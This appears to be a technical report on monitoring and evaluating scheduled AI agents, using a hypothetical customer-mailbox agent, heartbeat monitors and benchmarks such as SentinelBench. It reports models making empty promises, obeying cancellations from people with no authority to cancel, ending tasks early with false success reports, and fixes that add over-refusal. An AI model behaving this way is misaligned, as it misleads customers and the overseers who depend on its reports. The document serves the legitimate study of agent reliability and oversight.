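Two people labelled 300 of the open-weight models' responses between them without seeing the checker's verdicts, and 100 of these were labelled by both. They agreed closely on the outcome (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The checker's kappa with them was 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of its alarms, mostly because it had mistaken an open refusal or a question for an empty promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that the 45.9% would still be at least 31.5% if every such false alarm were discounted.

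The detector is less suitable for building a list of promises, because it found a promise in only 69% of the responses where the annotators found one.

The requests all invite a promise, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the same checker flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, and a human reviewer confirmed only seven of the 49 flagged cases examined. More than half of the 293 requests came from templates, and without tools these failed 51.7% of the time across the general assistant and customer support roles, compared with 26.2% for requests taken from voice-assistant commands. A support mailbox, where customers often ask for a follow-up, is probably closer to the benchmark than to the chat logs.

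Tang and colleagues compared three fixes:

- **State the runtime.** A paragraph in the prompt tells the model when it runs and what it can remember, but gives no advice.
- **Give instructions.** The prompt tells the model to call the right tool now or say that it can't help.
- **Check and rewrite.** The checker reads each reply, and the model rewrites the ones that fail.

A fix can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines a request it could have met. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

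| Fix | Failures with no tools (45.9% before) | Failures with a scheduler (14.8% before) | Over-refusals with a scheduler (6.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The mailbox agent has a scheduler, so the last two columns matter most for it. Stating the runtime made almost no difference in those columns. Rewriting worked best and caused little over-refusal, although it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the setup with memory.

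Rewriting replaces "I'll remind you at nine" with an admission that no reminder exists, but it doesn't add the missing tool call. The new message is more honest, yet the customer still gets no reminder, and the agent's follow-through rate rises because it has made fewer promises. The evaluator should therefore report the number of requests the agent declined alongside that rate.

An empty promise still belongs on the list because the customer is waiting for the result. In the parcel example, the evaluator can check on Monday evening whether the agent stored a wake-up for Thursday and whether its time and contents match what the agent told the customer.

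### Who may release a promise

Once a promise is on the list, people may try to take it off. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated company chat. Under the paper's rule, only the creditor, a person the creditor has named, or anyone the operator's policy authorises may release the agent. This right, which the paper calls "standing", doesn't depend on rank, so a manager doesn't have it by default.

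In each episode, an employee asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as deploying a service after its tests pass, and the assistant promises to do it. In most episodes, someone then tries to cancel the request, either directly or with a hint. The attempt may come from the employee, a colleague she has named, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After some unrelated messages, the condition comes true, and a program records whether the assistant acts. Six models went through 1,440 episodes, and the results come from the 1,080 that Wei and colleagues hadn't used to tune their prompts.

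The models made two opposite errors. Some carried out a promise after the creditor had cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did this in 69% of runs where the creditor cancelled directly, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Others dropped a promise when someone with no authority to cancel it said to. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never carried out a promise that the creditor had cancelled directly, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs where a colleague tried to cancel it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

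Some of these drops may be forgetting. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of the promises nobody had cancelled, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 64%. One of the six test tasks inflates these figures because it called for an announcement without supplying the text, and several models requested the text instead of posting.

A paragraph in the prompt explaining who may cancel a promise helped the larger models. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 28% of promises after someone with no right to cancel them did so directly or by hinting. With it, the rate fell to 1%. The paragraph hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, which still carried out 62% of released promises, down from 67%. Wei and colleagues also gave the models correct notes to consult, which reduced this error only if they included whether the promise was still open. Notes that only named the creditor made it worse in three of the four models that made the error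 often.

The evaluator can apply the same rule to the list. An item comes off if the creditor releases it directly, but a second-hand report ("she told me she doesn't need it") isn't enough until the creditor confirms it. A claim that the action is impossible needs checking.

The mailbox agent usually owes its duties to a customer outside the company. If a manager orders the agent to abandon the parcel report, the agent may have to obey, but the customer is still waiting. The evaluator should record that the company withdrew the promise, not that the customer released the agent from it.

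### One day of the mailbox agent

Suppose the evaluator makes the list for Thursday, the day the parcel report is due. A separate price record shows one change on the supplier's page.

| Step | What it changes | Items due |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the schedules | Adds 96 mailbox checks and one digest | 97 |
| Add event duties | The price changed at 11:20, so purchasing must know by 12:20 | 98 |
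| Add promises | A stock enquiry due by 12:00, a return label by 15:00 and the parcel report by 17:00 | 101 |
| Apply planned pauses | The company had announced mailbox maintenance from 02:00 to 04:00, which removes eight checks | 93 |
| Apply new dates | At 11:00 the customer with the stock enquiry agreed to wait until 16:00 | 93 |
| Apply releases | At 13:00 the customer who wanted the label wrote that she no longer needed it | 92 |
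| Reject invalid releases | At 14:00 a colleague in sales told the agent to forget the parcel report | 92 |

A change to the list counts only if it is made before the affected items are due. The maintenance removes checks because the company announced it beforehand. If the mailbox had gone down for two hours without notice, the eight checks would stay on the list, because otherwise no outage would affect the score. If the customer had agreed to the later time at 12:30, the agent would already have missed the noon deadline.

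Chopra and Singh find violations with a database query, and the same method works here. The query returns every obligation whose condition has been met but which has no matching result inside the window. Suppose the agent made 86 of the 88 remaining checks, sent the digest at 08:00, told purchasing about the price at 11:50 and answered the stock enquiry at 15:30, but never reported on the parcel. The query returns three rows, two for the missed mailbox checks and one for the parcel report. Attendance at the mailbox is 97.7%, and follow-through on promises is one out of two.

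### How errors in the list change the score

An obsolete item left on the list counts as a miss even though nothing was due. If the evaluator had overlooked the maintenance, attendance at the mailbox would have been 86 out of 96, or 89.6%. If the released return label had stayed on the list, follow-through would have been one out of three.

A duty that isn't on the list can't be counted as missed. The company's instruction tells the agent to check the mailbox but doesn't mention answering the messages in it, presumably because that seemed too obvious. Singh calls such duties implicit commitments, which everyone in a group takes for granted and nobody writes down. If 30 customers wrote on Thursday and the agent ignored three of them, the score above would be the same as if it had answered them all.

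Huang's reanalysis of 456 recorded runs from a telecom customer service benchmark shows how much results can depend on what the evaluator checks. The benchmark's own final-outcome test failed 231 runs. Adding a check against written rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. Not every flag is a confirmed failure, but the increase came from the added checks, not from any change in the agents' behaviour. Huang warns against treating the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance.

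Both errors fit into one formula. Suppose N promises were really due and the agent kept K of them. The list leaves out u of the promises, of which the agent kept k, and it includes o obsolete ones that the agent rightly ignored. Then:

Measured follow-through = (K − k) ÷ (N − u + o)

The agent described earlier kept 22 of its 40 promises, a true rate of 55%. If the list leaves out 12 of the broken promises, the measured rate is 22 out of 28, or 79%. If the list has all 40 promises but also includes 10 obsolete ones, the rate is 22 out of 50, or 44%. With both errors, it is 22 out of 38, or 58%, which is close to the true rate by accident, so a plausible score doesn't show that the list is correct.

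The bias is worst when the agent keeps the list itself. An agent that relies on its list to know what to do will probably break any promise it forgets to write down, and that promise won't be counted in its score. The missing entries are therefore mostly broken promises, and leaving them out raises the score. Developers who use this score to choose between versions of the agent may favour the one that writes down the least.

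Wei and colleagues tested a list of this kind by giving five models a ledger for recording promises and changes to them. The ledger helped the models act on valid cancellations. With it, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of the promises it had been released from, compared with 67% without it. But when the prompt didn't explain who may cancel a promise, the models recorded a message from someone with no right to cancel as a release in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model. With the explanation, the range was 0% to 68%.

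A ledger can therefore be useful to the agent and still be a poor basis for scoring it. The evaluator should build a separate list from the instructions, the messages and the price record, and have a person read a sample of the agent's replies for promises that the detector missed. Comparing this list with the ledger shows where the agent's records went wrong. On Thursday, the ledger might show the parcel report as released at 14:00 because the colleague in sales said so, while the evaluator's list still has it due at 17:00.

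## Detecting that an agent has stopped or is running without working

An evaluator can find the checks the mailbox agent missed by comparing the list of things due with the record. But if the agent stops on the first Tuesday of the month and the evaluator doesn't compare them until the end, customers may wait for weeks. Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large computer services running, has ways to detect such a stop within minutes. Most raise an alarm when a regular signal fails to arrive.

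### The dead man's switch

The name comes from trains, where the driver has to hold down a pedal or handle and the brakes come on if he lets go. A software version for the mailbox agent works like this:

1. The agent finishes a mailbox check and saves the results.
2. The harness then sends a short signal to a monitor on another machine.
3. The monitor starts a timer of 25 minutes, which covers the 15 minutes between checks and a grace period of 10 minutes for slow runs.
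4. If another signal arrives in time, the monitor restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the monitor alerts a member of staff.

Engineers call a signal that arrives at regular intervals a heartbeat. (Some agent harnesses use the same word for a periodic prompt that tells the agent to look over its duties.)

In the earlier example, an update at 03:00 on Tuesday erased the agent's 15-minute timer and left nothing in the error log. If the last check before the update sent its signal at 02:47, the monitor would alert the staff at 03:12. This works even if nobody foresaw the fault, because anything that stops the signal sets off the alarm.

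The monitor has to be independent of the agent. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a harness that shows its agent any overdue jobs at the start of each cycle. This may help an agent that has overlooked a job, but an agent whose cycles have stopped never sees the list. The monitor can also fail, so staff need some sign that it is running, such as a short message every morning.

The signal should come at the end of a cycle, because a run that starts may never finish. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* warns that when periodic jobs run too close together, the scheduler may kill a nearly finished run to make room for the next. Suppose that on a busy day each mailbox check needs 20 minutes, but the harness kills it after 15. A signal sent at the start of each run would arrive on time all day, even though the agent never finished a check.

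### Alive, finished and useful

A monitor can check for a running process, a finished cycle or a useful result. The table shows what each check would reveal about the mailbox agent.

| Fault | Process is alive | Cycle has finished | Output is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is off | Detects | Detects | Detects when the next output is due |
| An update erased the timer, so no checks start | Misses | Detects | Detects if somebody compares the digest with the mailbox |
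| A check hangs while it waits for the model | Misses | Detects | Detects if somebody compares the digest with the mailbox |
| The password has expired, and each check ends at the login page | Misses | Misses | Detects if somebody compares the digest with the mailbox |
| The agent reads a complaint and leaves it out of the digest | Misses | Misses | Detects only if somebody looks for that complaint |

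Cloud engineers know the pattern in the middle rows as gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines it as a state in which at least one application using a system detects a problem with it, while the system's failure detector reports that it is healthy. From their own experience, the researchers attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, but they don't give a count.

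In one group of Azure incidents, virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeats through a program on its physical host, and that local route still worked. The central manager therefore received regular heartbeats from machines that customers couldn't reach, and recovery began only when a customer complained. The mailbox agent would have the same problem if its harness answered health checks over the company's internal network while its connection to the mail provider was down.

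Automatic restarts can hide a gray failure or make it worse. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that was running out of capacity. A reporting bug hid the shortage, so the storage manager kept sending data to the server until the server crashed. After a reboot it looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. A failure detector eventually took the server out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

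Agent harnesses use restarts too. During a 23-day deployment with a single operator, Brady's system handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes of helper agents without manual intervention. Restarting is a good way to deal with brief faults, but the monitor should still count the restarts, because an agent that crashes and restarts every ten minutes will pass almost every health check.

A program can also fail partially, when some of its functions break while the rest keep running. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, examined 100 partial failures from five widely used open-source systems. In 48 cases some function was stuck, often while the heartbeat continued. Another 17 made an operation extremely slow, and 13 left part of the program running in an undefined state. Fifteen were silent failures such as lost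 data or wrong results. The program couldn't recover by itself in 68 cases, and the median time to diagnose the cause was six days and five hours. The sample came from bug reports that developers marked as critical, so it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and silent failures probably make up more than 15% of all partial failures.

Lou and colleagues built a tool that generates watchdogs to detect such failures. It searches a program's source code for operations likely to fail in real use, such as writing to a disk or waiting for another machine. It copies them into small checkers, which run regularly inside the same process without changing its data. If the disk hangs, the checker's test write hangs too, and the watchdog reports which operation is stuck.

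The test of the tool used reproductions of 22 real failures. The systems' own heartbeats detected none of them. The watchdogs detected 20, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, while four other kinds of detector together detected 14. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%. They were less effective against silent errors, because a checker can only recognise a wrong result if somebody has specified the right one.

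A watchdog for the mailbox agent could be a small program running on the agent's machine and using the agent's own password. Every few minutes it would log in, list the newest messages and save a test file. An expired password, a blocked connection or a full disk would make these checks fail, just as it would stop the agent. The watchdog wouldn't detect that the agent had read a complaint and left it out of the digest.

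### Stopped or only slow

An agent that goes silent may have stopped, or it may be taking longer than usual. A mailbox check might take two minutes at night and 20 on Monday morning, depending on how many messages there are and how busy the model provider is.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies systems in which messages and computations can take any amount of time, so nobody can tell a crashed process from a very slow one. It describes imperfect detectors by two properties. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed process. Accuracy limits how often it suspects a process that is still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by always suspecting every process or accurate by never suspecting any.

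"Eventually" is too weak for a support mailbox. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced it with three quantities that an engineer can measure:

- **Detection time** runs from the crash until the detector begins to suspect the process for good.
- **Mistake recurrence time** runs from the start of one false alarm to the start of the next.
- **Mistake duration** runs from the start of a false alarm until the detector withdraws it.

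The share of time a detector is right about a running process doesn't fully describe its accuracy. Suppose one detector raises a four-minute false alarm every 16 minutes, and another raises a one-minute false alarm every four minutes. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second interrupts the staff four times as often.

Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the simple timer described above. The timer restarts when a signal arrives, so a quick check leaves less time for the next one. If the 10:00 check finishes at 10:01, the timer runs out at 10:26, which gives the 10:15 check 11 minutes. If the 10:00 check finishes at 10:10, the 10:15 check gets 20 minutes. They solve this by giving each signal its own deadline, a fixed margin after the process is due to send it. For the mailbox agent, the margin can run from the scheduled start of each check. The monitor then detects a stop within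 15 minutes plus the margin, however long the previous check took.

To choose the margin, the company needs to know how long checks normally take. Suppose that 90% of them finish within three minutes of their scheduled start, 99% within eight minutes and 99.9% within 15 minutes. With 96 checks a day, the options are:

| Margin | Longest detection time | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
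|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 9.6 a day | 2.5 hours |
| 8 minutes | 23 minutes | About 1 a day | 25 hours |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | About 1 every 10 days | 10 days |

The 15-minute margin looks best here. It delays detection by seven minutes compared with the eight-minute margin, but removes nine out of ten false alarms. The evaluator also counts a check as missed at 15 minutes, so even when the agent is only slow, the alarm corresponds to a missed check. A company that receives urgent fraud warnings by email might prefer eight minutes and accept a false alarm a day.

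False alarms are harmful because people stop reacting to alerts. AgentKit Works, which sells automation kits for agents, describes an example on its page *Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?* The company's monitor sent five alerts in one day, and four were wrong. The next day part of the system did fail, and the company ignored the alert because it looked like the false ones.

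Some detectors adjust to the signal's recent timing. Chandra and Toueg describe one that lengthens its timeout after each false alarm. This suits a network whose delays vary, but if the mailbox agent gradually slowed down, the detector would keep allowing it more time. The company should therefore set an upper limit on the timeout.

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the choice between "trust" and "suspect" with a level of suspicion, φ, which rises as the silence continues:

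φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here t is the time since the last signal, and P(t) is the probability that the next signal takes longer than t to arrive. The detector estimates P(t) from the average and spread of recent intervals between signals, assuming they follow a normal distribution. If an operator declares the process dead when φ reaches 1, the estimated chance of a mistake is about 10%. It falls to 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3.

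Suppose the mailbox agent's signals arrive 15 minutes apart on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes. After 17 minutes of silence φ is 0.8, after 19 minutes it is 1.6, and after 21 minutes it is 2.9. The company could use several thresholds, for example marking the agent as late on a dashboard when φ reaches 1 and phoning somebody when it reaches 3.

Those percentages assume a normal distribution, which can be a poor fit. Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week with nearly six million heartbeats sent from Switzerland to Japan. At a threshold of 8, it still made many false alarms, although the formula implies one mistake in 100 million. The false alarm rate fell clearly as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, and significantly again between 8 and 12, where single lost messages stopped setting off alarms. Language model runs may have a similar pattern, with most checks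 taking a few minutes and a few taking far longer.

The detector also needs many recent signals, and in most of the tests it used the last 1,000. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a version in a toolkit for distributed programs, uses one heartbeat a second by default, so 1,000 take 17 minutes. The mailbox agent needs more than ten days to send as many. A single seven-hour outage in that history would raise the standard deviation from two minutes to about 13, and φ would then reach 3 after 55 minutes instead of 21. An operator using this detector for an agent should remove known outages from the history. For a job with a fixed timetable and few signals, a fixed deadline is simpler and easier to check.

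### Attendance targets and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for how often a service must do what it should over a stated period. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. If the company wants 99% attendance at the mailbox over 30 days, the budget is 1% of 2,880 checks, or 28.8, so the agent can miss 28 checks and still meet the target.

The budget doesn't limit how those misses are distributed. Twenty-eight missed checks in a row make an outage of about seven hours. The table compares three possible months, assuming that messages arrive evenly around the clock and that each check reads everything new.

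| Month | Attendance | Average wait until the agent reads a message | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 100% | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 28 separate misses | 99.03% | 7.6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 28 misses in a row | 99.03% | 9.6 minutes | 7 hours 15 minutes |

Even the average wait differs by only two minutes between the last two months, but the outage shows up in the longest wait. An attendance target therefore needs a second measure. The company can judge a past month by the longest gap between finished checks, and decide whether to act now by the time since the last one. It might require 99% attendance and no gap longer than one hour.

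The counting period also matters. If the company counts by calendar month, a 14-hour outage from 17:00 on 30 June to 07:00 on 1 July puts 28 misses in each month, and both months could still meet the 99% target. Counting over the most recent 30 days puts all 56 misses in one period.

The company can also use the budget to make decisions about the agent. If the agent has used 20 of its 28 misses by the tenth day, the company has a reason to postpone the next software update, because an update caused the outage at 03:00 on Tuesday.

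Attendance targets are based on the number of checks, but customers care about their messages. Teams that run data pipelines often set a freshness target, which limits how old data may become before the system processes it. For the mailbox, the limit could apply to the age of the oldest message the agent hasn't read. At 08:00 on Tuesday, a message that arrived at 03:10 would be four hours and 50 minutes old. The age of the newest message the agent *has* read is less useful, because it can reach several hours on a quiet night even when nothing is wrong.

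A freshness target also catches the expired password, because the unread messages get older even though the agent still runs every 15 minutes and sends its signal each time. The monitor should take the messages' ages from the mail server, since an agent that sees only a login page has no messages to report. Freshness can show that the agent read the mail but not that it dealt with it, since an agent that opened every message and did nothing more would still meet the target.

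### Skipping a run or running it twice

*Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, by Davidovič, explains how Google handles uncertainty about whether a job ran when a scheduler fails. Cron is the standard Unix tool for starting jobs at set times, and Google's version starts them across a data centre. If the machine in charge crashes while starting a job, its replacement may not be able to tell whether the job began. The replacement then risks running the job twice if it starts it again, or never running it if it moves on.

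Whether it is better to risk missing a run or running twice depends on the job. Davidovič points out that a clean-up job that runs every five minutes can safely miss a run, but a monthly payroll job can't. Running the clean-up twice does no harm, but nobody can take back a newsletter sent twice. Google generally prefers to skip a run, because it is easier to recover from a missed run than from a double one.

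Google's cron service also reduces the number of cases where it is unclear whether a job started. The machine in charge notifies its replicas before and after it starts each job, and gives the job a name that includes its scheduled time. If that machine fails halfway, its replacement looks up the names and starts only the missing jobs. These records show that cron tried to start a job at the right time, but not that the job succeeded.

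Google Cloud made the opposite choice for Cloud Scheduler, its scheduling service for customers. Each job runs at least once, and in rare cases more than once, so developers have to make sure that a repeated run does no harm.

An agent's duties may need both policies. Reading the mailbox twice is harmless, and a second copy of the digest is only a nuisance, but a second refund costs money. The company can let the scheduler repeat the mailbox check and protect the refund separately. It can give each refund an identifier, such as the order number, and have the payment system reject a second refund with the same identifier.

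The identifier should refer to the obligation rather than the text of the message, because a language model that runs twice may word its reply differently each time, or even promise one customer two different dates. A conventional program that runs twice will usually send the same email twice, so a filter can remove the copy by comparing text.

Skipping a scheduled run is safe only if someone finds out about it. Davidovič urges owners of cron jobs to monitor them, for example by independently checking their effects. If an agent's scheduler is designed to favor skipping, every skipped run will go unnoticed unless a monitor outside the scheduler checks that each run happened.

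### Why a clean exit doesn't mean finished work

Schedulers usually record how a run ended, which is not enough to measure attendance. In its documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic warns that the run history labels "succeeded", "failed" and "cancelled" describe how the session ended, not whether Claude did the work in the prompt. A run can count as succeeded even if the network blocked a request or a tool was missing, and the problem then appears only in the transcript. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic explained that the green status mark meant only that the session had started and exited without an infrastructure error.

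The labels can also change later. If a user archives the session of a successful run, the run's label becomes "Cancelled", so an evaluator who counts successes a month later would miss it.

Some runs stall or never start. Anthropic lists several causes:

- If the connection to the code-hosting site GitHub has expired when a run is due, the task skips its runs until the user reconnects. After 72 hours it turns itself off.
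- When the account reaches its usage limit, the service rejects further runs until the limit resets, unless the customer has paid for extra usage.
- When too many GitHub events arrive within an hour, the service drops the rest.
- A run may stop to ask for permission and wait until somebody answers.

According to the earlier documentation, runs had no approval prompts, so a monitor designed for that version might not account for a run that waits indefinitely. Anthropic notes that tasks on a user's own computer start only while the app is open and the computer is awake. In all these cases, a dead man's switch would detect that no cycle had finished.

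A run that exits cleanly after doing nothing is harder to catch. To detect it, the monitor has to check for an artifact, something the work should leave behind, such as a file, a sent message or a database entry. AgentKit Works reports that three of its scheduled jobs showed green for days while writing nothing. Its remedy is to list the files each job must write and treat a run that writes none of them as a failure. A program can compare a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, before and after the run, and report an error if the hash hasn't changed. The company has a product to sell and gives few details, but its account is consistent with what Anthropic writes about its own status labels.

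For the mailbox agent, a program could check the sent folder at 08:10 for a digest with today's date. This works better than checking the exit status because the digest comes at the end of a chain of steps. If the digest is missing, one of those steps failed, and the company doesn't have to predict which.

The program should take the time from the mail server. AgentKit Works found two jobs that recorded their scheduled times, although they ran six and twelve hours later. Any measure of the time since the last run would have been wrong for both.

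An agent can pass a check for a dated artifact without doing the work it is meant to record. On Tuesday, the digest goes out at 08:00 with the right date and the words "No new messages", although the agent hasn't opened the mailbox since before the update. Its hash also differs from Monday's, because the date has changed. The table compares four checks that the program could run at 08:10.

| Check | No digest | Monday's digest with a new date | Empty digest on a busy night |
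|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a digest this morning | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| The digest has today's date | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| The text has changed, apart from the date | Detects | Detects | Misses if Monday's digest listed any messages |
| The number of new messages matches the mail server's | Detects | Detects unless the numbers happen to match | Detects |

Only the comparison with the mail server reliably distinguishes a quiet night from an unread mailbox. Requiring the text to change would also cause a false alarm after two quiet nights in a row. A minimum length would be even worse, because the agent could meet it by padding the digest.

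The supplier's page needs a different artifact, because on most days the agent should send nothing to purchasing. The harness can save the price and the time at every visit, so there is a record even when the price hasn't changed. A program should read the price directly from the page, because a model that couldn't open the page might repeat yesterday's price from its notes.

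## Testing whether an agent keeps watch and wakes at the right time

A dead man's switch signals that an agent has stopped. Before the company gives an agent the mailbox, it also wants to know whether the agent will keep checking through weeks when little happens. Most benchmarks can't test this. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that in OSWorld, WebArena and many other tests of agents that use a computer, the agent strictly alternates between looking and acting, so it never has to decide how long to wait.

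In real use, agents spend much of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents and found that the median session was active for 20% of its lifetime. Between active periods, agents waited for a person's approval, another agent's result or the next instruction.

A test of waiting needs its own clock, events that happen whether or not the agent is checking for them, and a score that depends on when the agent acts. In one scenario from *GAIA2*, a benchmark set in simulated phone apps, the agent emails several friends to find a time for a party. The friends reply after different delays, and the agent has to wait for all of them before it books.

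Using the real clock is simplest, but testing a month of work then takes a month. A simulated clock can skip periods when nothing happens, as long as it doesn't skip ahead while the agent is in the middle of an action. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing agents that keep learning, runs its clock at normal speed while the agent is busy and skips ahead while the agent waits. It also passes the simulated time to the agent's harness, so the harness's scheduled jobs start on the simulated dates.

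### SentinelBench: watching for up to 40 minutes

Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, built 100 monitoring tasks in ten imitation web applications, including email, chat, a calendar and a stock-trading site. A task runs in four steps:

1. The test software loads a script of events and gives the agent an instruction, such as to tell the user when three more emails have landed in the junk folder.
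2. The script plays for ten minutes of real time. Emails arrive and prices move, and the event that matters comes at a random moment.
3. When the agent thinks it has finished, it opens a contact form to notify the user, which ends the task.
4. A query to the application's database checks the result, so the agent's own account of what it did doesn't affect the score.

In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch and report. In 42 active tasks, it also has to do something, such as open each chat to look for an attachment or apply for a job that mentions a certain skill. These 80 tasks also differ in how they state the condition. The agent can check an absolute condition, such as a project reaching 2,000 stars, with one look at the page, but to check a relative condition, such as gaining 200 more stars, it has to remember the starting count.

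Under this division, watching the supplier's page for a new price is passive and relative, while checking the support mailbox is active because the agent has to open the messages.

### Tasks whose event never comes

In the remaining 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. These tasks detect agents that report success without having seen anything. An agent passes a passive task if it reports at any point after the event, so one that ignored the page and always reported after nine and a half minutes would pass about 36 of the 38 passive tasks but fail all 20 no-event tasks.

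They also catch an agent that gives up. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, passed only 70% of them when it waited with a tool called `sleep`. In some runs it closed the task early with a message that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user. The user had asked to be told when another person mentioned them, so reporting that she hadn't done so yet did not complete the task.

The table shows the results for three models, each with two waiting tools. Reaction time runs from the event to the contact form.

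| Model and tool | All tasks | No event | Passive | Active | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 75% | 95% | 92% | 50% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 68% | 70% | 76% | 60% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| GPT-4o, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | 63% | 12% | $0.13 | 23 s |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 46% | 100% | 53% | 14% | $0.29 | 49 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | 50% | 24% | $0.01 | 60 s |
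| Qwen 3.5 9B, `sleep` | 49% | 95% | 39% | 36% | $0.02 | 124 s |

The overall pass rate overstates how well the weaker models perform, because an agent that does nothing passes every no-event task. GPT-4o with `sleep` passed 46 tasks, but 20 of them required no action. It passed only 26 of the 80 tasks with an event, or about a third. An evaluator should therefore report no-event tasks separately.

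Reaction time can mislead in a similar way, because it covers only the tasks the agent passed. GPT-4o with `wait_for` looks fastest, but it handled only 29 of the 80 events. The models also ran on different servers, so the times are best for comparing the two tools on the same model.

### Sleeping or waiting for a condition

The `sleep` tool pauses the agent for a number of seconds that the model chooses, and then the model checks the page again. With `wait_for`, the model describes a condition in plain language and sets a time limit. The tool saves the page's text and compares it with the current text every second. When the text has changed, the tool calls the model to check whether the change meets the condition. It makes these calls at most once every ten seconds at first, and later at most once a minute. The tool wakes the agent when the model finds that the condition is met or when the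 time limit is reached.

GPT-5.4 cost about five times as much with `sleep` as with `wait_for`. Agents with `sleep` slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task, compared with six with `wait_for`. The difference in success is less certain. GPT-5.4 passed seven more of the 100 tasks with `wait_for`, but five of those seven were no-event tasks, and the gap could be due to chance.

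Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the script so that GPT-5.4 had to watch for up to 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 over 40 minutes | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Highest cost of a task | $10.59 | $31.15 |
| Median reaction time | 55 s | 39 s |

Most failures with `sleep` came from stopping too early. With `wait_for`, the agent was somewhat more likely to miss the event and still be waiting at the end. These failures need different fixes in the mailbox agent, because after the first it is no longer watching for messages, while in the second it is still waiting but doesn't notice one.

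All three models did worse on active tasks with `wait_for` than with `sleep`. The `wait_for` tool compares only the text of the open page, so it probably misses an attachment inside a closed conversation. It also reloads the page at intervals that grow from three to eight minutes. On a page that doesn't update by itself, a price change could go unnoticed for up to eight minutes, which is harmless if the purchasing department only needs to know within an hour.

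SentinelBench doesn't test some kinds of watching. Its events come at artificial times, and most of them leave a lasting trace, such as an email that stays in the inbox. A one-minute price dip would be harder to catch. The longest task lasts 40 minutes, but the company wants an agent that watches for months. GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting, and nobody appears to have published SentinelBench results for newer models, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

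### What a longer wait costs

In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) simulated waits of up to 24 hours. They work for Corvic AI, which builds an agent harness. In their simulation, a small model waits for a remote job to finish and then reports the code the job returns. The table gives the average number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, which customers pay for.

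| Way of waiting | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 15 minutes and keep the whole history | 273 | 6,169 | 152,025 |
| Check every 15 minutes and see only the current status | 198 | 2,089 | 11,881 |
| A script watches the job and wakes the agent once | 203 | 202 | 212 |
| The agent leaves a note, and a second model wakes it | 915 | 947 | 923 |

The first row grows so quickly because the model rereads all its earlier checks at every new one. If a check costs c tokens and each check adds h tokens to the history, then n checks cost:

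nc + h × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

For long waits the second term dominates, and doubling the wait nearly quadruples token use. This matches the simulation, where token use rose from 41,273 at 12 hours to 152,025 at 24. The mailbox agent checks at the same interval. A harness that starts each check afresh avoids most of this token use, but it has to store open promises somewhere else.

The last row is Corvic's own design, which costs about 4.5 times as much as the script but lets the agent describe what it is waiting for in ordinary prose. In a separate simulation, the second model never woke the wrong agent, but it failed to pass on nine of 250 events (3.6%). These failures are silent drops, because an agent that misses its only wake-up keeps waiting without an error. Both simulations used easy tasks and one small model, so the pattern of costs is more useful than the exact figures.

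A script needs something it can check easily and inexpensively. If every check requires a login or a paid service, the agent has to limit how often it checks. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the weaknesses of the usual rules for timing checks. Checking at fixed intervals can delay detection, checking close to the expected time can miss an early change, and checking less often each time the agent finds no change can delay detection after a long quiet period. They trained a small program to decide when to check. When very few checks were allowed, it caught as many events on time as the best of these rules with 16% to 33% fewer checks.

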